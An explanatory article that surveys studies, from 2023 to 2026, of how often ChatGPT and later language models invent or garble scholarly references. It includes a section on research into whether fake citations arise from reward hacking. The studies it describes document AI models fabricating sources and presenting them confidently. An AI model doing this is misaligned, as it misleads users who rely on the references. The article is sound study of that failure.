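# Fabricated citations from ChatGPT: the Walters and Wilder study and later audits

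## What Walters and Wilder tested and found in 2023

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that nobody ever published. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, produced many of them when its first users asked it for sources. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters, a librarian at Manhattan College, and Esther Wilder, a sociologist at Lehman College in New York, measured how often this happened. They had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews, half with the model GPT-3.5 and half with its successor, GPT-4, and then searched for every work cited. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these rates describe ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reported a rate of 7.1% for a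 later model, on different questions.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a passage. After each prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine the model's predictions. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the finished model keeps only these weights and no copies of the training text. If a user asks for an article on e-cigarettes with web search switched off, the model generates a reference piece by piece without looking it up: a surname that goes with the subject, a recent year, a title made of words common in such titles, then a journal, a volume and page numbers. The result may match a real article exactly, particularly a famous one, or it may match nothing, and it will look the same either way. Because the process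 includes some randomness, the same request can produce different references the next day. Walters and Wilder suspected that the software also tried, with partial success, to recognise references and copy them exactly.

Besides citing works that don't exist, ChatGPT can get the details of real works wrong. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, print one ChatGPT answer that does both. Two of its references, to papers by "Chen" and "Kwon", are fabricated. A third, to a paper by "Telfer", has the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed number (the paper's identifier in the main medical database). These are citation errors, and a reader can still find the paper by searching for its title.

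### Six earlier audits

Complaints about invented references began within months of ChatGPT's release, and Walters and Wilder found six studies that had already counted them systematically. Their tabulation looks like this:

| Subject | Model | Texts | Citations | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 18 | 94% |
| Medicine, various questions | GPT-3.5 | 20 | 59 | 69% |
| Radiology | GPT-3 | 88 | 343 | 64% |
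| Rheumatology | GPT-4 (uncertain) | 3 | 19 | 58% |
| Medicine, papers for the general public | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 115 | 47% |
| Medicine, research protocols | GPT-3 | 50 | 178 | 17% |

Together, the six cover 732 citations, of which 51% were fabricated. That average deserves less weight than the variation among the six rates. Nearly half of the citations come from the radiology audit, *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3* by Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, which appeared online in 2023 and in a journal issue dated 2024. The highest rate, from the geographer Terence Day, is based on 18 citations, and the rheumatology rate, from *Quality of citation data using the natural language processing tool ChatGPT* by Hueber and Kleyer (2023), is based on 19.

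The 17% at the bottom of the table is harder to attribute to a small sample. It comes from *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, in which Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to propose 50 research topics for medical undergraduates in India and then write a full protocol for each, with references. Five researchers searched for all 178 references and could not find 28. They used a lenient rule, counting a reference as real if a search turned up any part of the article, its abstract or its full text. They also let ChatGPT choose the topics, which may have skewed the exercise towards subjects well covered in its training text. The pooled rate for the other five audits is 62%.

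The fabrication rate also varied widely within a single audit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used one template for all their prompts and changed only the medical field and the angle. In papers on healthcare disparities, 66% of the references were fabricated, compared with 34% in papers on recent advances. Of the ten fields, lung medicine had the highest rate, with 9 of 12 references fabricated, and immunology had the lowest, with 1 of 10. Those groups are tiny, but the differences across angles and across fields were both statistically significant. By mid-2023 it was fairly clear that ChatGPT often invented references, at least in medicine. None of these six audits compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on the same tasks, and only the five geography texts came from outside medicine.

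### How the 2023 test worked

Walters and Wilder chose 42 topics typical of papers in first-year composition courses at American universities. The topics included the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effects of Brexit on the British economy, the historical origins of the idea of purgatory, and the pros and cons of molten salt reactors. They avoided specialised science because first-year students seldom write about it.

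Walters and Wilder gave each topic to each model once, in a fresh conversation, in the first week of April 2023. They told ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words, with a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources such as journal articles and books. ChatGPT's replies were limited in length at the time, so the first reply always broke off early, and the researchers typed "Please continue" until the text reached its bibliography. They ignored anything after the first bibliography.

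Neither model followed the instructions fully. No paper was longer than 1,400 words, and the average was 834 words for GPT-3.5 and 1,003 for GPT-4. Twelve of the 42 GPT-3.5 papers listed fewer than five works, while every GPT-4 paper listed at least five. The 84 papers contained 636 citations, 222 from GPT-3.5 and 414 from GPT-4. Every cited work, real or not, was at least broadly relevant to the paper's topic, and 93% of the cited works were scholarly.

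The researchers searched for each citation on Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the Directory of Open Access Journals, PubMed, the citation index Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat, and the websites of publishers and journals. Amazon and WorldCat were useful because about a third of the citations were to books, which PubMed would not be expected to list. When a work still seemed not to exist, the researchers browsed the journal volume or issue where it should have been and searched the publisher's site. These checks made them less likely to mistake an obscure work for an invented one.

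Walters and Wilder counted a cited work as real if they found an actual publication that matched, or nearly matched, both the title and the authors, even if every other detail was wrong. If ChatGPT credited a real article to the wrong journal, they recorded a citation error but still counted the article as real. They counted errors in authors, titles, dates, journals, publishers, volumes, issues and pages, along with omissions that might make the text hard to find. They ignored matters of style such as capitalization. For 12 very old books, including the *Summa Theologica*, they also disregarded the publisher and edition.

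A stricter rule would have counted some "real but wrong" references as fabricated, and a looser rule would have done the reverse. This is one reason fabrication rates differ between audits.

### What they found

The fabrication rate depended heavily on the type of work.

| Type of work | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-3.5: fabricated | GPT-4: cited | GPT-4: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 128 | 73% | 255 | 18% |
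| Books | 78 | 23% | 126 | 8% |
| Book chapters | 10 | 70% | 23 | 70% |
| Websites | 6 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| All works | 222 | 55% | 414 | 18% |

Most of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from journal articles. GPT-4 cited twice as many articles as GPT-3.5 but fabricated about half as many, roughly 47 compared with 93. Articles made up around 60% of the citations from both models, so a change in the mix of sources does not explain the improvement. GPT-3.5 was already much more reliable on books than on articles, fabricating fewer than a quarter of its book citations.

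GPT-4 fabricated book chapters far more often than other works. It cited only 23 chapters, under 6% of its total, but they account for about 16 of its 74 fabricated citations. When either model made up an article, it named a real journal 98% of the time, and the made-up books all named real publishers. Made-up chapters, however, were often placed in books that didn't exist either. This happened with 57% of the fabricated chapters from GPT-3.5 and 19% of those from GPT-4. Confirming that a journal exists therefore does little to show that a suspicious article is real, and the reader has to find the article itself.

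Among the citations to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 had at least one substantive error. Most of the errors were in numbers. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong volume, issue or page for 34% of its real articles and chapters, and GPT-4 for 13%. The year was wrong for 22% of all real works cited by GPT-3.5 and 16% of those cited by GPT-4, and for older works the date given was often the date the text went online. Titles and authors were mostly right, with title errors in 6% of the GPT-3.5 citations and 3% of the GPT-4 ones, and author errors in 14% and 6%. These errors were usually small, such as one author's initials attached to the next author on the list. That result is partly due to the matching rule, under which a reference with a badly wrong title or author would have counted as fabricated.

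Bhattacharyya and colleagues had found a much higher error rate a few months earlier, with errors in 87% of GPT-3.5's citations to real works. Much of the difference is probably because they asked for a PubMed number with every reference. That number was wrong 93% of the time, more often than any other detail, and they suggested that the results might have looked better without it. Walters and Wilder did not request identifiers, so their references had fewer details that could be wrong.

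People also make citation errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite older checks of peer-reviewed journals in which between 4% and 48% of references contained some inaccuracy. Both 2023 error rates fall within that range, though the checks did not all count the same details. The chatbot's reference lists therefore differ from human ones because they include invented works, not because they get details such as page numbers wrong.

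The study reports fabrications and errors separately, but a student who wants to paste a reference list into an essay needs to know how many references are both real and free of substantive error. For GPT-3.5, about 45% of the cited works were real and 57% of those had no substantive error, so about 26% of all its citations met both conditions. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 62%. These combined figures barely depend on the matching rule, because moving a doubtful reference from "fabricated" to "real but wrong" changes both published rates but not the share of sound references.

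The fabrication rate fell by two thirds between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the number of fabricated citations in an average paper fell only from about 2.9 to about 1.8, because GPT-4 listed more works per paper (9.9 on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-3.5). A student who switched from GPT-3.5, which was free, to GPT-4, which cost $20 a month in August 2023, would have received around six sound references per paper instead of one or two.

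A web link did not show that a reference was real. ChatGPT included links in very few of its references, and GPT-3.5 included them more often in fabricated references (18%) than in real ones (5%), so a link in a GPT-3.5 paper was, if anything, a reason for suspicion. The percentages work out to about 27 links in all the GPT-3.5 papers together, of which 3 led to the cited work. For GPT-4, about 19 of 33 links did.

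Formatting did not help users identify fabricated references either, because real and fabricated references had the same faults. Every citation broadly followed American Psychological Association style, but more than 40% had some small formatting error, nearly always too many capital letters in a title. Users could not rely on asking the chatbot, because several earlier authors had found that ChatGPT often answered wrongly when asked whether a citation was correct. Only one of the 84 papers, generated by GPT-3.5, included a warning that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources. Walters and Wilder thought that teachers could use nonexistent references to spot machine-written essays, and expected few such references to remain in the final versions of published articles.

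ChatGPT also fabricated content in the text of the papers. Five of the 84 "literature reviews" were written as empirical studies with made-up methods and results, and one from GPT-4 included invented correlation coefficients and *p* values. Walters and Wilder noticed these while reading the papers and did not systematically count false statements.

### How far the figures reach

Walters and Wilder published no confidence intervals. If each citation is treated as independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about 48% to 61% for GPT-3.5 and from about 14% to 22% for GPT-4. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because references in the same paper share a topic and tend to be real or fabricated together. The overall difference between the two models holds despite this uncertainty, but the comparison for chapters is much weaker, because the matching 70% rests on 7 works out of 10 and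 roughly 16 out of 23. With so few works, GPT-4 could have been considerably better or worse at chapters than GPT-3.5, and the study might not have detected it.

The researchers also used a single prompt wording and ran each topic once per model. ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, so a second run would have produced different reference lists, and the study can't show how much the rates would have changed. Other prompts did produce different rates. Scimex's *ChatGPT is getting better at citing research*, a news summary of a study in *JAMA Network Open*, reports a test in which researchers asked the same two models about learning health systems and requested supporting journal articles. In that test, 98% of GPT-3.5's references and 20.6% of GPT-4's were fake.

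The broad topics probably made both models look better than they would on most research questions, because much more has been written about subjects like Brexit. Joy Buchanan, Stephen Hill and Olga Shapoval ran one set of economics prompts through both models. Economist Writing Every Day's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that over 30% of GPT-3.5's citations and over 20% of GPT-4's did not exist. Reliability fell as the prompts became more specific, which supports the point about broad topics. Across this and the other two tests, GPT-4's rate looks fairly steady at around a fifth. GPT-3.5's ranges from about 30% to 98%, so the 55% from Walters and Wilder is best read as the rate for first-year essay topics under one prompt.

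The study checked whether the cited works exist and whether their details are right, but not whether they support the sentences that cite them. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner had examined a similar question in radiology. They could find 124 of the 343 references in their audit, and only 47 of those contained enough information to answer the question ChatGPT had been asked, or about 14% of all the references it supplied. That audit tested an older model on specialist questions, so the figure does not carry over to essays on topics such as Stonehenge. But some of the 62% of GPT-4 references that passed every check in the 2023 study may well not have supported the claims they were cited for.

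## Later tests of models answering from memory

Several teams have since run similar tests on newer models, mostly with web search switched off, and found fabrication rates from about 10% to 98%. The rates vary partly because small, cheap models invent far more references than large ones. Much of the remaining variation comes from how each team asked for references and decided which ones were real. The best evidence on progress comes from a team that gave 26 models the same task. The fabrication rate was 61% for GPT-3.5, 36% for GPT-4o (released in May 2024), and 14.5% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

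### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, came closest to repeating the 2023 study. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. For each of three psychiatric disorders, they requested a general overview and a narrower review of digital treatments. They decided whether a cited work was real by nearly the same rule as Walters and Wilder. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 citations, or 19.9%.

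| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. The rates therefore fit the idea that a model is more reliable on subjects that came up often in its training text. Asking for a narrower review raised the fabrication rate for binge eating but not for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so every cell in the table describes a single text. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is wide enough to take seriously, but the differences between general and narrow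 reviews are much less certain. The team also did not report whether web search was off, so the 19.9% rate may not reflect memory alone.

Of the 141 real works, 77 were cited without errors, so 44% of all the citations were fully correct. The most common error was a wrong DOI, the permanent code publishers give an article. GPT-4o also attached DOIs to 33 of its fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on other subjects.

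Differences between whole fields are at least as large. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on 101 topics and collected 69,557 citations. The share he classed as fabricated was 27% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate science and 50% in structural engineering, his own field. He points out that AI researchers put most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

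Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a similar spread within computer science. They asked 13 models for references in 40 computing fields, and the average fabrication rate ran from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1, the most reliable of the 13, fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. (These field averages include runs with web search, which changed most models' rates very little.)

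### Recent papers

A reference's year predicts fabrication even better than its subject does. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, 28% of those dated 2000 were fabricated, and the share rose steadily to 99% of those dated 2025. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so few papers from 2025 could have been in their training data.

For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to answer 144 research questions, each in a paragraph with five references. They asked first with no date limit and then with a range of years that ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. Without the limit, they matched 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's to real works. With it, those shares fell to 12% and 2%. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the date range, so checking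 the dates alone would have flagged few of the references that the researchers could not match.

Naser also compared requests for foundational papers with requests for recent advances, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. He gives average fabrication rates of 55.0% for foundational papers and 74.1% for recent ones. These don't fit his overall rate of 41.7%, which should lie between them. The overall rate includes answers in which the models picked papers from a list he had supplied, which may have lowered it, but he does not publish the breakdown. The direction of the effect agrees with the other two studies, but the two averages are not reliable enough to quote.

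### One task for 26 models

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked each of 26 models to supply the missing reference in full, with an identifier. They repeated the requests many times and classified 24,518 responses. They called a reference fabricated if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The table shows 11 of the 26 models.

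| Model | Released | Fabricated | Declined | Real, with a working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| Ministral 3B | December 2025 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
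| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 77.6% |
| Mistral Small | March 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 40.2% | 0.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% |

The remaining responses in each row named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. For instance, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

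Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, and across the five models released in 2026 the figure was 35.3%. Neither average describes a typical user's experience, because both depend on which models the team included. Mistral Small produced about half of the fabricated references in the 2026 group, and Grok 4.3 produced more than a quarter. The other three models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, come to about 16% together. Wherever a developer had models of different sizes in the test, the smallest one cited the fewest real papers.

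### What declining does to the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate in the table, but it declined more than half of the requests, replying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Its percentages correspond to 382 responses: 199 refusals, 39 fabricated references and 144 references to real papers. Fabricated references made up 10.2% of all responses and 21.3% of the 183 responses that contained a reference.

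Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. A hundred such requests to Opus 4.8 would produce about 10 fabricated references, compared with 18 or 19 from Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. For someone checking a reference that Opus 4.8 has already supplied, the relevant figure is 21.3%, the share of its supplied references that were fabricated. By that measure, Opus 4.8 ranks fourth instead of first, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

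Declining also has a drawback, since Opus 4.8 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in only 35% of its responses, less than half the share for Opus 4.6. If it had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented a reference, its remaining answers should have been more reliable than those of a model that answered nearly everything. They were slightly less reliable, which hints that Opus 4.8 also declined many times when it would have given a correct reference. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 183 answers, on at most 69 passages.

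### Real papers with invented coauthors

Topaz and colleagues also checked the details of the 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier. The journal was right in 97% of them and the year in 96%, but the list of authors was right in only 52%. The models usually got the first author right and then made up the rest. The team did not count shortening the list with "et al." as an error, so the errors were in names the models gave.

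This problem varies even between models that name real papers equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 79% of those references, and Sonnet 4.5 in 29%. Every detail was right in 54.6% of all responses from Opus 4.6, the best result of any model, and in 19.9% of those from Sonnet 4.5.

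Walters and Wilder had found far fewer author errors, 14% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4, partly because they counted a reference as real only if its authors matched as well as its title. They may have counted a reference with one real author and five invented ones as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues identified papers by title and identifier, so they counted such references as real.

### Why the rates conflict

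Some models appear in more than one of these studies, and their fabrication rates differ widely from study to study. The figures given here from Xu and colleagues cover only runs without web search, in which the 13 models they tested had fabrication rates from 15% to 95%.

| Model | Naser, strict matching | Naser, looser matching | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29% | 14% | 15% | 44% |
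| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 12% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 18% | not tested | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 17% | not tested | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 23% | not tested | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 60% | 51% |

The two columns for Naser describe the same references. He scored each one from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record. His headline fabrication rates, which range from 11.4% to 56.8%, count every reference scoring below 80 as fabricated. With a cutoff of 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 41.7% to about 17%. He had a language model with web search look up 75 of the references that scored between the two cutoffs, and it found 71. The lower rates are therefore probably closer to the truth, and more than half of the references his headline figures count as fabricated appear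 to be real works with garbled details.

Zhao and colleagues counted doubtful references separately. Without a date limit, they classed 24% of GPT-4o's references as real, 28% as fabricated and 48% as unresolved. When they checked 35 unresolved references from all four models by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved. GPT-4o's fabrication rate in this test could be anywhere from 28% to 77%, depending on how the unresolved references are counted. The choice of databases also matters. This team's software searched only Crossref and Semantic Scholar, whereas Linardon and colleagues, who found a 20% rate for the same model, searched by hand and browsed the journals before they stopped looking for a reference.

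Differences in matching cannot fully explain the results, because Xu and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues both matched titles with a similar cut-off and still got 15% and 44% for DeepSeek V3.1. Their tasks were also very different. A model listing papers in a field can name famous ones, and the real papers that came up most often in the computing test were landmarks, whereas filling a gap in a passage requires a paper on one particular point. But the computing test required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and no other text, so a model could not decline, or stop when it had no more real papers to name. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse there than on the biomedical passages.

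The choice of passages probably also raised the biomedical rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. The models had no real original to recover there, and there may not have been an obvious real paper to cite instead. They rarely reproduced the printed fabrication and generally invented a new one. The team adjusted its results for differences in which passages each model had seen, but it kept the same mix of 50 passages with fabricated references and 19 others, so the adjusted results do not show how the models would do on ordinary passages.

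### Asking, repeating and checking

Naser also ran 3,030 prompts that requested no references, with instructions not to cite anything, and found no references in the answers. He concluded that the request to cite causes the fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models followed his instructions. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared prompts that did and did not ask for citations. Asking for them sharply increased fabrication in models that had been further trained to answer as assistants. Three base models, trained only to continue text, fabricated less when asked, so they must have invented some references without being asked.

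References that recur when a request is repeated are more likely to be real. In Naser's data, 29% of the references that a model gave only once in three attempts were real, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Of the references that three or more models gave, 96% were real. The 89% and 96% figures may be inflated because some of his prompts included a list of real papers to choose from, and those papers would naturally recur across attempts and models. Xu and colleagues supplied no such list and also found that real references recurred across runs much more often than fabricated ones.

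Models did badly when asked to judge whether references were valid. Xu and colleagues took 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers and asked each of their 13 models to classify them, with web search switched on. The average score was 38 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 36. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56 by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. Random guessing would score about 50, so scores as low as 38 are odd. Counting unusable answers as wrong could explain them, so the test is better evidence that these models were unreliable checkers than of how unreliable they were.

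### Progress since GPT-4

None of these teams retested GPT-4, so the 2023 result can only be compared with results for GPT-4o. Under nearly the same matching rule, GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references in the student essays and GPT-4o fabricated 20% in the mental-health reviews. The topics differed, but there is no sign of improvement. On the biomedical passages, the fabrication rate for OpenAI's main models stayed about level for a year and a half, at 36% for GPT-4o, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for GPT-5.2, before falling to 14.5% with GPT-5.5. Anthropic had already reached 13% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

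The gain is larger when every detail has to be right. GPT-5.5 met this standard in 48% of its responses, compared with at most 14% for GPT-4o. Some of this progress may come from newer training text that covers more of the recent literature, rather than from a change in how the model produces references.

The newest model in these tests of scholarly references is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested later models on a different kind of citation, the sections of Thai law that bear on a court case. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of theirs, while weaker models invented many. Statutes number their sections in order, so a wrong guess will often match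 a section that exists. An invented article title will almost never match a real one, so the newest models could still fabricate papers much more often than sections of law.

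## Why models invent references, and what web search changes

The best-supported explanation for invented references is that a language model has seen most papers too rarely to recall them, but has seen enough reference lists to always produce something in the right format. Training also seems to favour answering over declining, although no experiment has shown that a particular reward causes the fabrication. Web search does not remove the problem. In the most detailed test, three models with search got every detail right in only 50.9% of the records they supplied, even though the researchers had named the papers they wanted. Results improve a great deal when ordinary software copies the record from a database instead of the model writing it out.

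### Prediction, copying and bad data

Bhattacharyya and colleagues blamed next-word prediction itself, since a model that predicts likely words has no separate way to distinguish true statements from false ones. Walters and Wilder thought this explanation was incomplete. They reasoned that if ChatGPT only predicted likely words, all its references should be fabricated or wrong in some way, yet many were right in every detail. They therefore suspected that the software tried to copy references exactly, and that fabrications appeared when it failed to identify which text to copy.

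A model can produce an exact reference by prediction alone, without a special copying process. If a reference appeared many times in the training text, each piece of it makes the next piece nearly certain. Suppose a reference has 40 pieces, and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. A model that gets each piece right 99% of the time will get the whole reference right about 67% of the time. At 95% per piece, that falls to about 13%. A small difference in how well a model has learned a paper can therefore determine whether it produces a perfect reference or a garbled one.

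Walters and Wilder also discuss a suggestion by Sanchez-Ramos and colleagues, who blamed inaccuracies and inconsistencies in the training data. Bad data could explain some wrong page numbers, since published reference lists contain many such errors, but it doesn't explain most invented papers well. If models were copying fabricated references from their training text, the same ones should recur often, but they seldom did in the repeated runs by Xu and colleagues.

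### What a model can recall

A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, while an obscure one appears in a handful. The model learns the format of a reference equally well from both kinds of list. When someone asks for a source on an obscure point, the model can therefore format a reference easily but has little information about relevant papers to put in it.

If this account is right, models should be more accurate about works that other papers have cited more often. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Niimi found this pattern in 2025, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. The logarithm means that going from 10 citations to 100 counts for as much as going from 100 to 1,000. According to Niimi, models seem to have memorised a paper's details once it has around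 1,000 citations, which most papers never reach. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, but the higher fabrication rates for unfamiliar subjects and recent years also fit this account.

The errors often look like partial recall. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* describes titles that combined two similar studies, author lists that included researchers from related work, and PubMed numbers that were wrong by a single digit. Papers with distinctive titles and authors seemed to be cited more accurately, though the team did not measure this.

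Poor recall explains which references go wrong. It does not explain why a model supplies a reference at all when it could decline.

### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because standard training and tests reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, an explanation Naboulsi summarises. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%, and if it lost three points, only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not measure how much each contributes.

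Naboulsi tested a more specific idea, whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to capture. Here the measure would reward answers for looking well sourced, even when they aren't. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The study reports full results, and its answer is "possibly, but not proven".

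The main experiment used 12 freely downloadable models, covering four stages of training in each of three families. The first stage was the base model, followed by supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns to imitate example answers), training on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and the final release. Each model answered 900 questions on case law, medicine and other academic subjects under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted how many answers contained at least one fabricated citation.

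In the models trained beyond the base stage, asking for at least two citations raised that share from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning citations, raised it only to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Some of the rest comes from the way Naboulsi counted, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one.

Other results fit reward hacking less well. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply across the training stages for questions about obscure but real works, where an honest answer is hard to give and a fake one is tempting. It rose about as steeply for well-known works. Three additional models did not change this conclusion. Most of the increase also came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times those of the base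 model after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training, and they rose no further in the final release. Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation and offers no reward to exploit. A model may simply have learned from its examples that good answers come with sources. (The base models' low rates are not a sign of care, since only 5% to 21% of their answers cited anything.)

Naboulsi also built a scorer that used surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right, and had no information on whether the works existed. It rated the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only about 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore favour models that fabricate more. The study did not examine the rewards developers had used, and instruction-following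 could explain the main result just as well, because a model that follows instructions will supply citations whether or not it can recall any. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The percentages are also less certain than the differences between prompts. A language model judged most of the doubtful citations, and in a hand check of 150 citations, 78% of those marked as fabricated were fabricated. Naboulsi did the hand checking alone.

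One of the four prompts told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all 12 models, this prompt cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. How often models guess therefore depends partly on their instructions, although this figure does not show whether the citations they left out would have been wrong.

### A signal inside the model

If a model's internal state differed between real and invented references, software might be able to use that difference to make the model decline to give an invented one. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, using probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one,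 so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Naboulsi first trained a probe on about 4,000 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. It scored 0.95 on statements of that kind but 0.43 on citations, which was no better than chance. A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.89 on citations from questions outside its training set. A probe based on question difficulty scored only 0.52, so difficulty did not explain the result.

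This model's internal state therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, and that difference is distinct from the one between true and false general statements. This is far from showing that the model encodes whether a paper exists. The probe read the internal state at the words of the citation, so it may have detected the subject or the type of source instead. Naboulsi also had to use a compressed copy of the model and lacked the computing power to repeat the test on the 70-billion-parameter version.

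### Models with web search

With web search on, the system sends a query and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model still writes the reference piece by piece. The reference can be wrong because the search missed the paper, or because the model wrote down the wrong details after the search found it.

Rao and Callison-Burch chose 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked three models with search for each paper's record in BibTeX, a standard format for reference data. Because each prompt gave the title and at least the first author, the test mainly measured citation errors and gives little evidence of how often the models would invent a paper. The table shows the share of records in which every detail was right.

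| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| Seldom cited, 2015–2025 | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 23% | 29% | 39% |

Overall, 50.9% of the records were fully correct, as were 83.6% of the individual details. The share of correct details was 92.7% for popular papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1% of all details missing and 1.8% invented. The check on authors was lenient because it covered only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, the share of correct author lists fell from 91% to 80%, so fewer records would also have been fully correct under a stricter test.

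They conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. The results for popular papers support this. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 records, nearly all for popular papers, and still got 85% of the details right.

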